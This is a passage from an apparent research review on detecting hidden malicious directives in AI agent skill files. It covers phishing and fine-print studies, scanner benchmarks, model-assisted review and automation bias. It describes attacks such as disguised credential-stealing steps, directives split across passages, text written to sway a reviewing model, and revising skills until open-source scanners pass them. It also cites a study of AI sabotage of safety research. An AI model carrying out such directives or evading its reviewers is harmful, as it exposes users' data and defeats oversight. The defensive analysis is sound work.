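One small experiment did tell people to look for malicious changes. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, showed 19 people sets of four sentences from online terms of service and asked them to pick the modified one. A program had made the changes by inserting three, five or eight words chosen to confuse software that detects unfair clauses. As a control, one question had no altered sentence.

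Participants found strange-looking insertions more easily. They caught each insertion that contained word fragments or special symbols more than 90% of the time, and some said that apparent spelling errors stood out in a legal text. When the program had to avoid most word fragments, participants were slower and less accurate. They also tended to find longer insertions more often than short ones.

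The paper gives no overall hit rate to compare with the 25% expected from guessing one sentence in four. The finer comparisons are shaky because there were only 19 participants, all of whom the researchers knew personally. More importantly, the inserted words made no sense in the contract, so participants could find them just by noticing bad English. A person who wrote a false backup step into a skill would use normal sentences. The experiment offers some reassurance that people can spot clumsy machine-made text, but it hardly tests whether they can recognise a harmful instruction that reads well.

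### What courts do for people who don't read

Someone who accepts a bad contract without reading it has some protection, because US courts can refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair or would come as an unfair surprise. When several Londoners agreed to give up their eldest child for free Wi-Fi, the company behind the stunt said a court probably wouldn't enforce the clause, according to KQED's *Companies are sneaking soul sales and zombies into user agreements for fun*. A harmful clause usually has no effect until somebody tries to rely on it, which leaves time to challenge it.

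This protection has gaps. In Argentina's case, the court sided with the creditors' surprising interpretation. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, also found that fine print harms people who later discover that a seller deceived them, even if they never read it when they signed. Some victims may therefore never start a dispute.

An agent that follows a hidden directive can send a user's private keys to a stranger within seconds, and no court can undo the disclosure. Missing a harmful directive can therefore do more harm than missing a harmful term in most contracts, and people who skip instructions the way almost everyone skips consumer terms may be taking a greater risk than they realize.

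A proposal from contract law suggests a partial substitute for the court. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* recommends that sellers be able to enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they disclose it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. The equivalent for a skill would be a short list of its sensitive actions, with software that blocks anything not on the list. The blocking is essential because an attacker would leave the worst action off the list. Pandey and colleagues found that, in at least one major agent, the existing field for listing tools does not block unlisted ones.

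A contract clause can also be dangerous only because of what another part of the document contains or leaves out. Bondholders can often demand early repayment if the government fails to pay its other debts. That is reasonable when the contract defines "debts" as foreign-currency bonds. Some contracts lack that definition, and Scott and colleagues point out that a pay dispute with a single local firefighter could then count as a default. A reviewer who checked only the repayment clause would see nothing unusual. Similarly, an instruction to "save a copy to the usual place" is harmless unless another file in the skill defines the usual place as a stranger's server. Two reviewers who each read one of the files could both approve them in good faith.

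## What does phishing research show about spotting deception in text?

The sender of a phishing email poses as someone the recipient trusts and asks them to do something, such as open a link or enter a password. Researchers have tested people on phishing far more than on any other kind of hostile text. Many of these tests mix honest messages with hostile ones, so unlike most of the code and contract studies, they measure false alarms as well as correct detections.

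### Ability and willingness to flag

A reader can catch more phishing either by getting better at telling the two kinds of email apart or by flagging more of everything. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, measures these separately. Ability is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone who flags honest and hostile emails equally often has a d′ of zero. Willingness to flag, or *response bias*, is usually given as *c*:

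$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

A positive *c* means the reader is reluctant to flag, and a negative one means the reader flags readily.

Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019), in *Better Beware*, give detailed results from an experiment they first reported in 2016. They asked 152 people to check the inbox of an imaginary office worker. Participants saw a cartoon about how to detect phishing, then judged 19 phishing emails and 19 legitimate ones. On average they caught 56% of the phishing and wrongly flagged 23% of the legitimate emails. From these averages,

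$$d' = z(0.56) - z(0.23) \approx 0.15 - (-0.74) = 0.89$$

and *c* is about 0.29, so participants were somewhat reluctant to flag. The careful reader in the first section's example, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a d′ of about 2.9. In terms of AUROC, that reader scores 0.98 and the average participant about 0.74, assuming the same bell curves as before.

With a d′ of 0.89, changing how readily someone flags emails only exchanges one kind of error for the other:

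| How readily the reader flags | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever | 8% | 1% |
| Seldom | 23% | 5% |
| As in the experiment | 56% | 23% |
| Very readily | 90% | 65% |

In *Gone phishin'* (2016), a Carnegie Mellon press release, Canfield says some participants identified most of the phishing, but only because they suspected nearly everything. One legitimate test message was an attention check that asked participants to mark it as not phishing. So many found it suspicious that the researchers had to drop it.

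More suspicion can still be useful. Participants left about three quarters of the phishing links unclicked, so they were more cautious when deciding whether to click than when deciding whether a message was phishing. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, conclude that changing people's response bias has a greater net benefit than improving their ability. Greater suspicion suits someone choosing a single skill better than it suits a marketplace, which would drive authors away if it rejected 65% of honest skills.

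Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Canfield and colleagues pooled the results of this experiment and a second one with 98 people, and found that participants who were 90–99% sure of their answer about a phishing email were right only 56% of the time. The share of people who recognised a given phishing email ranged from 15% to 85%, but average confidence stayed between 80% and 90% for every email.

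It isn't clear how well such tests predict what happens outside the laboratory. The 98 people in the second experiment had software on their home computers that recorded their activity. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, found no relation between people's detection scores and malicious software or files on their computers. The 2019 analysis did find that people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files. But 84 of the 93 people with usable data had at least one such file, leaving only nine without one for comparison.

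### Why rare attacks are easier to miss

Half the emails in that experiment were phishing, while less than 1% of real emails are. Rarity makes most flags wrong even if the reader's behaviour stays the same, as the first section showed. It can also change the behaviour. This is the *prevalence effect*, and a leading explanation of it runs as follows:

1. The reader sees one harmless item after another and comes to expect the next to be harmless too.
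2. The reader then needs stronger evidence before calling something a threat.
3. The reader also gives up searching sooner, because a longer search hardly ever turns anything up.
4. Misses rise, and false alarms usually fall.

The effect first became prominent in experiments on visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

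Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, which kept the share of scans with cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were found by all six readers. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the hospital, where they thought the patients were real.

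*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently change. The average is probably somewhat too high, because the shifts were larger in smaller studies and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices.

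The shift toward answering "nothing here" was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "nothing here" was correct, which reinforces the habit. Moderators of skills rarely get immediate feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller than in many laboratory studies.

Without feedback, rarity can instead lead people to flag more. In some experiments, people sorting items into categories with unclear boundaries began to include milder cases as clear ones became rare. The boundaries of "malicious" are unclear too, as the disagreements among security researchers showed. A moderator who seldom sees an obvious attack might therefore start to flag carelessly written skills that aren't malicious, while still missing well-disguised attacks.

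How often people miss a threat may depend on how rare that kind of threat is, as well as how rare threats are overall. In a game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If 1% of skills were malicious and attackers used 20 disguises equally often, each disguise would appear in one in 2,000 skills.

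### Does the effect carry over to email?

The evidence from email is thinner and less consistent. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had people each process 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks), and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

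Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". Better filters make attacks rarer, which leaves people worse at catching those that get through. The same could happen to moderators who review what a good scanner lets through. But the study had only 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). If the three groups were about equal in size, the students in the 1% group saw only about 33 attacks between them.

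Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that people did worse when phishing was rare, but in their data rarity made people less able to tell phishing from legitimate emails. Performance was close to chance in all three experiments, so it had little room to fall. Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails, and more of them, with phishing at 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell the emails apart, their willingness to flag them, or how often they missed phishing.

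People probably miss rare targets more often in text too, as they do in many visual tasks, but these studies don't establish how large the effect is. Reading a skill is also slower than glancing at a picture, which may matter. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that misses dropped when people could correct an answer they had just given, apparently because many misses came from pressing the usual key too quickly. A moderator who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day could make the same slip, and an undo button would be easy to add. According to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, later work found that corrections helped only marginally when the search was difficult, so an undo button probably wouldn't do much against a well-disguised directive. Another possible remedy is to plant some threats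 on purpose so that they are less rare.

### When a message fits the reader's work

A company that sends its staff fake phishing emails can get almost any click rate it wants by making the emails easier or harder to spot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale, which combines two judgements to rate that difficulty.

Raters judge how hard a phishing email is to recognise by two factors. The first is the number of cues that could give it away, such as spelling mistakes, a strange link, a missing logo or a threat. Emails with fewer cues are harder to recognise. The second is how well the cover story fits the recipient's work. Raters consider whether the email imitates a real workplace process, is relevant to the person's job, matches something else going on at the time, and seems risky to ignore. They subtract points if recent training or warnings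 have covered the same trick. An email with few cues and a close fit is rated very difficult. One with many cues and a poor fit is in the easiest class, but a close fit keeps an email out of that class even if it has many cues.

*Categorizing human phishing difficulty* proposes a scale for rating how hard phishing messages are to detect, based on several years of phishing exercises on staff doing their normal jobs. It reports that phishing is much harder to detect when the premise matches the user's work. An invoice would look odd to a nurse but routine to someone who pays invoices all day. The match mattered because it affected how deeply people thought about the message and which consequences worried them.

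For hidden directives, how well the harmful step fits the stated purpose is likely to matter more than visible cues, because a competent attacker can remove spelling mistakes and choose a purpose that suits the step. By the logic of the Phish Scale, the false credential backup belongs in the hardest class, because it fitted its premise and had few visible cues. However, NIST designed the scale for emails, so a score for a skill would need to be tested separately with real readers.

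The scale also suggests that expertise can make people easier to deceive, because those who know a process well are more likely to accept a step that looks like part of it. A developer who regularly sets up automatic backups may find a new backup instruction less surprising than a novice would, but the developer is also better able to check where the files go.

### What training achieves

The largest recent field trial found very little benefit from training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months. They sent the employees ten simulated phishing emails and randomly assigned each person to a control group or to a type of *embedded training*, which appears when someone falls for a simulated attack. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage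 points lower than the control group's. How recently employees had taken the annual security course made no significant difference.

The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. The Phish Scale would predict this pattern, because nearly everyone has a reason to care about a vacation policy.

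The training had a weak effect partly because people spent a minute or less on the training page in about three quarters of cases. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. The trial is therefore better evidence about training as companies usually deliver it than about what a willing student could learn.

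In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) reached a similar conclusion at another large company. Over 15 months, more than 14,000 employees received simulated phishing during their normal work. Embedded training didn't make them more resistant and may have made some more likely to fall for later attacks, possibly because the training page made employees feel that the company was protecting them.

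The same study found that warnings attached to suspicious emails did help, and that a button for reporting such emails let employees act together as a detector. Their reports allowed the company to identify new attacks quickly, the workload was acceptable, and employees kept reporting throughout. This suggests that a marketplace could gain more from an easy way to report suspicious skills than from teaching every user to spot them. But every employee has to deal with incoming email, while most people who install a skill may never open its file.

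Other trials had better results. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues, 2009) tested embedded training on 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Trained people still did better after 28 days, and a second lesson helped further. The training didn't make them less willing to click links in legitimate emails, which suggests it did more than make them cautious. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) tested training on 409 employees of a German public office. They were still significantly better at sorting emails after four months, but not after six months.

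These results may differ from those of the UC San Diego trial partly because the researchers measured different things. The German employees were sorting emails in a test, so they knew to look for phishing. A person at work has to think of phishing before training can help. Similarly, in the code-review experiments, asking reviewers to look for security problems raised the hit rate several times over. UAlbany's *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing* reports that a one-sentence warning to be cautious improved detection and offset some of the harm from multitasking. A reminder at installation may therefore help more than a course taken months earlier, though people would probably start to ignore it if it appeared every time.

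### Phishing written by machines

Older advice was to look for bad grammar and an impersonal greeting, and some of the phishing emails in the Carnegie Mellon experiment had both. A language model can easily remove these signs and add details about the recipient.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Personalised emails from human experts got 54%, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote without human help. AI emails written with some human assistance got 56%. The groups had only about 25 people each, too few to show that the AI system and the experts were equally good, but the results do show that many recipients clicked on emails written by AI. The generic emails weren't personalised,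 so the gap between 12% and 54% is mostly evidence about the effect of tailoring an email to its recipient.

In 2025, Heiding and Lermen sent phishing emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable because the people and emails were different. Both studies measured whether people clicked, not whether they could tell that a machine had written the email.

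In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already identified well over 90% of the phishing emails, including some that seemed harmless to people, and raised few false alarms. It was judging the intent behind the emails, which is more useful than working out who or what wrote them. Honest people also use language models to write skills and project notes, so evidence that a machine wrote a file is almost no help in judging whether the file is malicious. Polished prose doesn't show that a file is safe either.

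### Reading without an inbox's clues

Someone who suspects an email can immediately check the sender's address and the link. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the link was the most reliable cue. Instruction text sometimes has an equivalent, such as the wrong documentation address that Hoppe described, but many directives contain no address. For example, an instruction to include private notes in every summary could leak information through a channel the user set up.

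Commands are also easier to question in an email than in a skill, where they are normal. An email that asks for a password is unusual, and more so if the request is urgent. An order to hide something from the user may be a similar warning sign in a skill, but an attacker can leave it out. Instruction text is probably harder to judge than email for this reason. It is also usually longer, so a reader is more likely to stop searching before reaching the harmful line.

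The reader of a skill should at least have more time. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 university students and staff to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. One group had five minutes for all of them, and the other could work at its own pace. The unhurried group had a d′ of 1.19 and the hurried group 1.00. Someone with no bias towards either answer would judge 72% of emails correctly at the higher d′ and 69% at the lower.

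More time helped only a little, but even the unhurried group took just 10 to 15 minutes, or about 17 to 25 seconds per email. They also had only the email to look at. People tended to trust fake messages with the proper logos of well-known companies and to distrust two real messages that looked unprofessional. Looking longer at a convincing logo probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

An auditor with ten minutes for one skill can do things that participants in Jones and colleagues' email experiment couldn't, such as looking up who owns a server or comparing the file with the original it claims to copy. An auditor who makes these checks may therefore do better than the experiment's 56% hit rate. A moderator who gives each file 20 seconds and sees one malicious skill in several hundred would probably do worse.

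## Does help from a language model make review reliable?

Human reviewers run short of time, and a language model can read files for very little money. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) paid about $4 to $9 to have a large commercial model judge 1,000 skills. A marketplace could afford to have a model read every file in full, and again after each update. But the model may miss a hidden directive, and a person who sees the model's assessment may not do better than the model alone.

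### Rules and models

Most scanners use fixed rules, a language model or both. SkillSpector, one of the scanners on ClawHub, can use both, according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*. Its rules look for known signs of trouble, such as suspicious strings and dangerous commands. They are fast and always give the same result for the same skill. An optional language model then compares what the skill claims to do with what its code appears to do.

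Scanners that use rules and no language model do badly on unfamiliar attacks. *MaliciousSkillBench* tested three such scanners on skills from three collections. One found none of the malicious skills and another found 2.5%, both with very few false alarms. The third found 25.3% but also flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills, so it was about twice as likely to flag a harmless skill as a malicious one.

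### Attacks in code and attacks in prose

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners, in 12 configurations, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded harmless skills on ClawHub. They counted attacks that put harmful code in a skill separately from those that put harmful instructions in its prose. The last column of the table applies the formula from the first section to each scanner's overall hit rate.

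| Scanner | Code attacks found | Prose attacks found | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that would be right if 1% of skills were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% | 4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, model-based | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% | 5% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% | 2% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% | 4% |

Sentry's scanner had the highest hit rate, 98.4% across all attacks, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills. The other scanners in the table did much worse on prose than on code. According to the study's abstract, 98.4% is the best scanner's rate on code and it "collapses" on prose, but the detailed results don't support this.

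A scanner can detect harmful code by looking for the actions it has to take, such as opening a file or contacting a server. Harmful instructions in prose are harder to detect because many legitimate skills also give the agent a role and tell it how to answer. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model-based scanner found only about a third of the skills that made an agent give biased or false answers.

The results for prose attacks may be too favourable. A model wrote most of the malicious skills. The researchers kept a prose attack if the agent that ran it either obeyed the harmful instruction or noticed and refused it, so some of the attacks they kept were obvious enough for an agent to recognise.

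Real malicious skills have a drawback as test cases, because a few campaigns account for most of them. VirusTotal's service found 21.6% of the whole set but 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that came from real marketplaces. Most of those 703 tried to install malware, which VirusTotal is good at recognising, but it found only three of the 33 that stole credentials.

### Showing the model less text

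A model can also miss a directive because there is too much harmless text around it. Etteib and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on almost 135,000 skills. Reading whole files, it found the 37 of 82 disguised skills mentioned earlier. When it saw only selected passages, it found 68. The selection takes five steps:

1. A program divides the file into passages along its existing structure, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
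2. A much smaller model reads the whole file, with a prompt asking it to understand how the agent should behave. The prompt tells it not to judge whether the skill is malicious.
3. The program records the small model's *attention*, a set of weights for how much the model draws on each earlier word as it processes later ones, and adds up the weights in each passage.
4. It keeps the five passages with the highest totals.
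5. DeepSeek judges each of these passages with a little of the text around it. If any of them scores above a fixed threshold, the system flags the skill.

Passages can be ranked by how much attention the agent's model gives them, on the assumption that an instruction can't influence the agent without that attention. A harmful instruction should therefore rank fairly high, even in a file full of honest ones. In a laboratory test with planted attacks, the harmful passage was among the top five 86% of the time and among the top ten 95% of the time. Counting suspicious keywords also reached 86% with five passages, but keeping ten didn't help, because this method can't select a passage that contains no keyword.

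The figures of 37 and 68 out of 82 overstate how well the two methods perform, because the reviewers looked only at skills that at least one method had flagged. The 82 therefore include no skill that both methods missed. Both methods found 23 of the 82, another 45 were found only by reading selected passages, and 14 only by reading whole files.

We can roughly estimate how many disguised skills both methods missed by comparing their finds and the overlap, as biologists do to count animals. Checking selected passages found 68 disguised skills, checking whole files found 37, and 23 were found both ways. If the two methods missed skills independently, there were about 68 × 37 ÷ 23 ≈ 109 disguised skills, and both methods missed about 27. The hit rates would then be about 62% for selected passages and 34% for whole files. If both methods tended to miss the same skills, the true rates would be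 lower. The estimate also leaves out the 121 flagged skills whose labels the reviewers disputed.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from selecting passages. In the laboratory test, DeepSeek found 10 of 21 planted attacks when it judged every passage separately and 11 when it judged only the top five. Judging short passages one at a time may therefore matter more than choosing the right ones. Selection did make some difference in another sample of 65 malicious skills, most of them undisguised, where three selected passages per skill were enough to find 63 and three random passages were enough to find 54.

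Judging passages separately has its own weakness, since an attacker could divide a directive between two passages that each look innocent.

### Unfamiliar skills

Scanners that learn from examples can be much less accurate on material unlike those examples. *MaliciousSkillBench*, published in August 2026, trained a simple classifier on the words in labelled skills. When the test skills came from the same collections as the training skills, the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. On three new collections, it still found 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in the old collections and treated other styles as suspicious.

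Huang and colleagues used the same benchmark to test commercial models and a small model they had trained for the task, also called SkillScreen. In the table, "familiar" means that SkillScreen's training included skills from the same collections, and "new" means that it did not.

| Model | Familiar: found | Familiar: harmless flagged | New: found | New: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
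| GPT-5.5, shown eight labelled examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5, with more reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 33.7% | 1.1% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |

GPT-5.5 is a general model from OpenAI, and in the first and third rows it saw no examples from either group. Its lower score on the new collections therefore probably means that those attacks were harder to recognise. Asking it to reason for longer didn't help. The models read only the main file of each skill. Some malicious skills may have had all their harmful content in other files, so a perfect score may have been impossible.

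If 1% of skills were harmful, about half of GPT-5.5's flags would be right at the rates in the first row, compared with 4% for Sentry's scanner. That would suit a marketplace with few moderators, but would suit a cautious user less well because the model misses so many harmful skills. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because GPT-5.5 gives only a few distinct probabilities, and the highest threshold that catches 99% of malicious skills in the familiar collections also flags 91% of the harmless ones.

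The two models behaved differently on one of the new collections, which contains 90 harmless skills and 90 malicious ones written from the same template but with different commands. For example, a harmless skill might check how much disk space is free, while its malicious counterpart deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 180. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones, so it was evidently responding to the commands and not just to the file's appearance.

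No published test on malicious skills seems to cover the stronger models released later in 2026. They may well do better, but a stronger model doesn't guarantee a better scanner. Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard with two different models on the same set of real skills. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills it caught with the share of its flags that were right, was 0.16 out of 1 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6.

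Yang's team also looked at why scanners fail. False alarms often came from flagging a sensitive action, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill's task required it. In some misses, the scanner found the harmful behaviour but rated it too minor to block, or a later check by a language model dismissed the finding. Rewriting the best scanner's prompts to address these failures improved its average score in eight of nine settings, so part of the problem is in the instructions people give the model.

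### Giving the model more to go on

A reviewer who has only the text must guess what a skill will do, and a trial run can replace some of the guesswork. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested this on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. An agent tried out each skill in an isolated environment. It performed only safe actions and kept a record of the ones it refused to carry out. A set of other models then reached a verdict from different combinations of evidence:

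| Evidence | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and results of fixed rules | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and record of the trial run | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The record of the trial run made the biggest difference. Cisco's scanner with a small language model also found 68 malicious skills but flagged 40 harmless ones. Without the language model, and with a different rule for what counted as a flag, it found 73 malicious skills and flagged 33 harmless ones.

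Part of the improvement may have come from a second model's opinion. The agent in the trial runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which is probably stronger than the models that gave the verdict, and its refusals were part of the evidence. The test was also small. With five false alarms in 60, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. The researchers had not checked for themselves that the skills they counted as harmless really were.

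*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which the language model only translates. It turns each instruction into basic operations, such as "read this file" or "send this data to that address". Software connects these operations to the skill's scripts, and fixed rules check whether private data could reach an untrusted destination. This suits attacks like the altered presentation skill, where the theft is visible only when the prose and the backup script are read together.

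Averaged across five models, Zhao's system found 95.2% of 117 malicious skills. Its average accuracy implies that it also flagged about 24% of 117 harmless ones. Using the system, followed by further tests and manual checks, the team confirmed that 627 of 66,157 skills on ClawHub (0.95%) were malicious. The system can find real attacks, but people still have to sort through many false alarms.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model reviews reliably. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a model flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 harmless ones. With so few harmless skills, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%.

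### Do people do better with a model's help?

Two older studies from OpenAI suggest that language models do help reviewers. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries of texts. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The criticisms also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead, a task fairly similar to finding a disguised directive.

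McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did similar research on program code, including code in which people had deliberately inserted bugs. Their model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

Both studies used models that are now very old. More recently, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that people with AI help scored an AUROC of only 0.59 at recognising sabotaged research, and that the best models probably did better on their own.

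A broader review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

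Nobody seems to have measured how well people find hidden directives with a model's help, so it is unclear which of these cases applies. A good model may already be better than a typical user at finding most disguised directives, and the user could then make the review less accurate by overruling it. But a project maintainer may know things that aren't in the file, such as which server the company uses for backups, and could therefore catch directives that no model could recognise from the text. The maintainer and the model together might then do better than either alone.

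### Trusting the model too much, or not at all

People often accept a wrong suggestion from software even when they know enough to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists assessed 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

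The experienced radiologists had training and a professional duty to check, and they still did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. People who install skills usually have neither. If a scanner reports that a skill is safe, they will probably read it less carefully or not at all, and so miss any harmful directive the scanner missed.

False alarms cause the opposite problem, because people who see many pointless warnings learn to dismiss them. Researchers call this *alert fatigue*. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users ignored about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate but only about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings often result from harmless mistakes by website owners, so users had some reason to ignore them. Certificate warnings also looked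 different from the others, so false alarms may not explain the whole gap.

Skill scanners may flag so many skills that users soon stop reading the warnings, as happens with certificate warnings, and miss those on the few skills that are malicious. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on more than 84,000 ClawHub skills and found that 91.4% of the skills had at least one finding rated "low" or above, and 50.4% had one rated "high" or above.

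### When both miss the same directive

Suppose that a person and a model each review a skill without seeing the other's verdict, and that a flag from either one is enough to stop it. A harmful skill then gets through only if both miss it. Let *m*₁ be the share of harmful skills that the person misses and *m*₂ the share that the model misses. The share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

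The first term is the probability that both miss a skill if their misses are independent, and the second term corrects for overlap. The correlation *ρ* is positive if the person and the model tend to miss the same skills, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events, which is the joint probability minus *m*₁*m*₂, divided by the product of the standard deviations √(*m*₁(1−*m*₁)) and √(*m*₂(1−*m*₂)).

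For example, let the person miss 80% of disguised directives and the model miss 40%:

| How the misses overlap | *ρ* | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | −0.61 | 20% |
| Independent | 0 | 32% |
| Somewhat | 0.2 | 36% |
| The person finds nothing that the model missed | 0.41 | 40% |

If a model misses 40% of harmful skills, a person who catches only one in five can still reduce the misses to 32%, provided that the person's misses are independent of the model's. If the correlation between their misses is 0.2, half of that benefit disappears. If the person accepts every skill the model labels safe, there is no benefit.

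Huang and colleagues' results are enough to calculate this correlation for two models. In the test on familiar collections, GPT-5.5 missed 419 of 1,500 malicious skills, and SkillScreen missed 42 skills in every one of its five training runs. 33 skills were missed by both models, compared with about 12 if the misses had been independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.19. A person's misses might overlap less with a model's, since a person has different knowledge. But several of the skills that SkillScreen missed have no sign of malice in their main file, and a person who read only that file would miss them too.

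Blocking a skill when either the person or the model flags it also increases false alarms. If the person wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills and the model 23%, together they flag about 27%, assuming their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but let through every harmful skill that either one missed. Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added two older kinds of security tool to the best skill scanners. Blocking a skill if any of the three flagged it brought no real improvement. Blocking it only if all three flagged it reduced the false-alarm rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the hit rate fell to about 36%.

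### The attacker writes what the model reads

A reviewing model has another weakness that ordinary software doesn't have. It receives the skill's text along with its own instructions, so the text may influence its verdict. The hidden requests for favourable reviews in research papers, mentioned earlier, were attempts to do this. An attacker may not need a direct request, because a false assurance that a company has approved a server could influence the model's verdict as it could a person's.

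Huang and colleagues sensibly told their commercial models to treat each skill as untrusted, but they didn't measure how much this helped. In the laboratory tests by Etteib and colleagues, most misses happened because DeepSeek judged the harmful passage to be innocent after the small model had picked it out. This shows that a model can let a harmful passage through even when it has been pointed out. It doesn't prove that the wording swayed DeepSeek, which could simply have misjudged the passage.

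Zhao and colleagues' design offers some protection because the verdict comes from fixed rules, which an assurance can't change. But a model still translates the instructions, and a misleading sentence could cause it to omit or misdescribe a step.

Many scanners are open source, so an attacker can run one before publishing a skill and revise the text until it passes. The hit rates in these tests come from fixed sets of attacks, so a scanner may do considerably worse against skills written to evade it.

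## What makes instruction text easier to audit?

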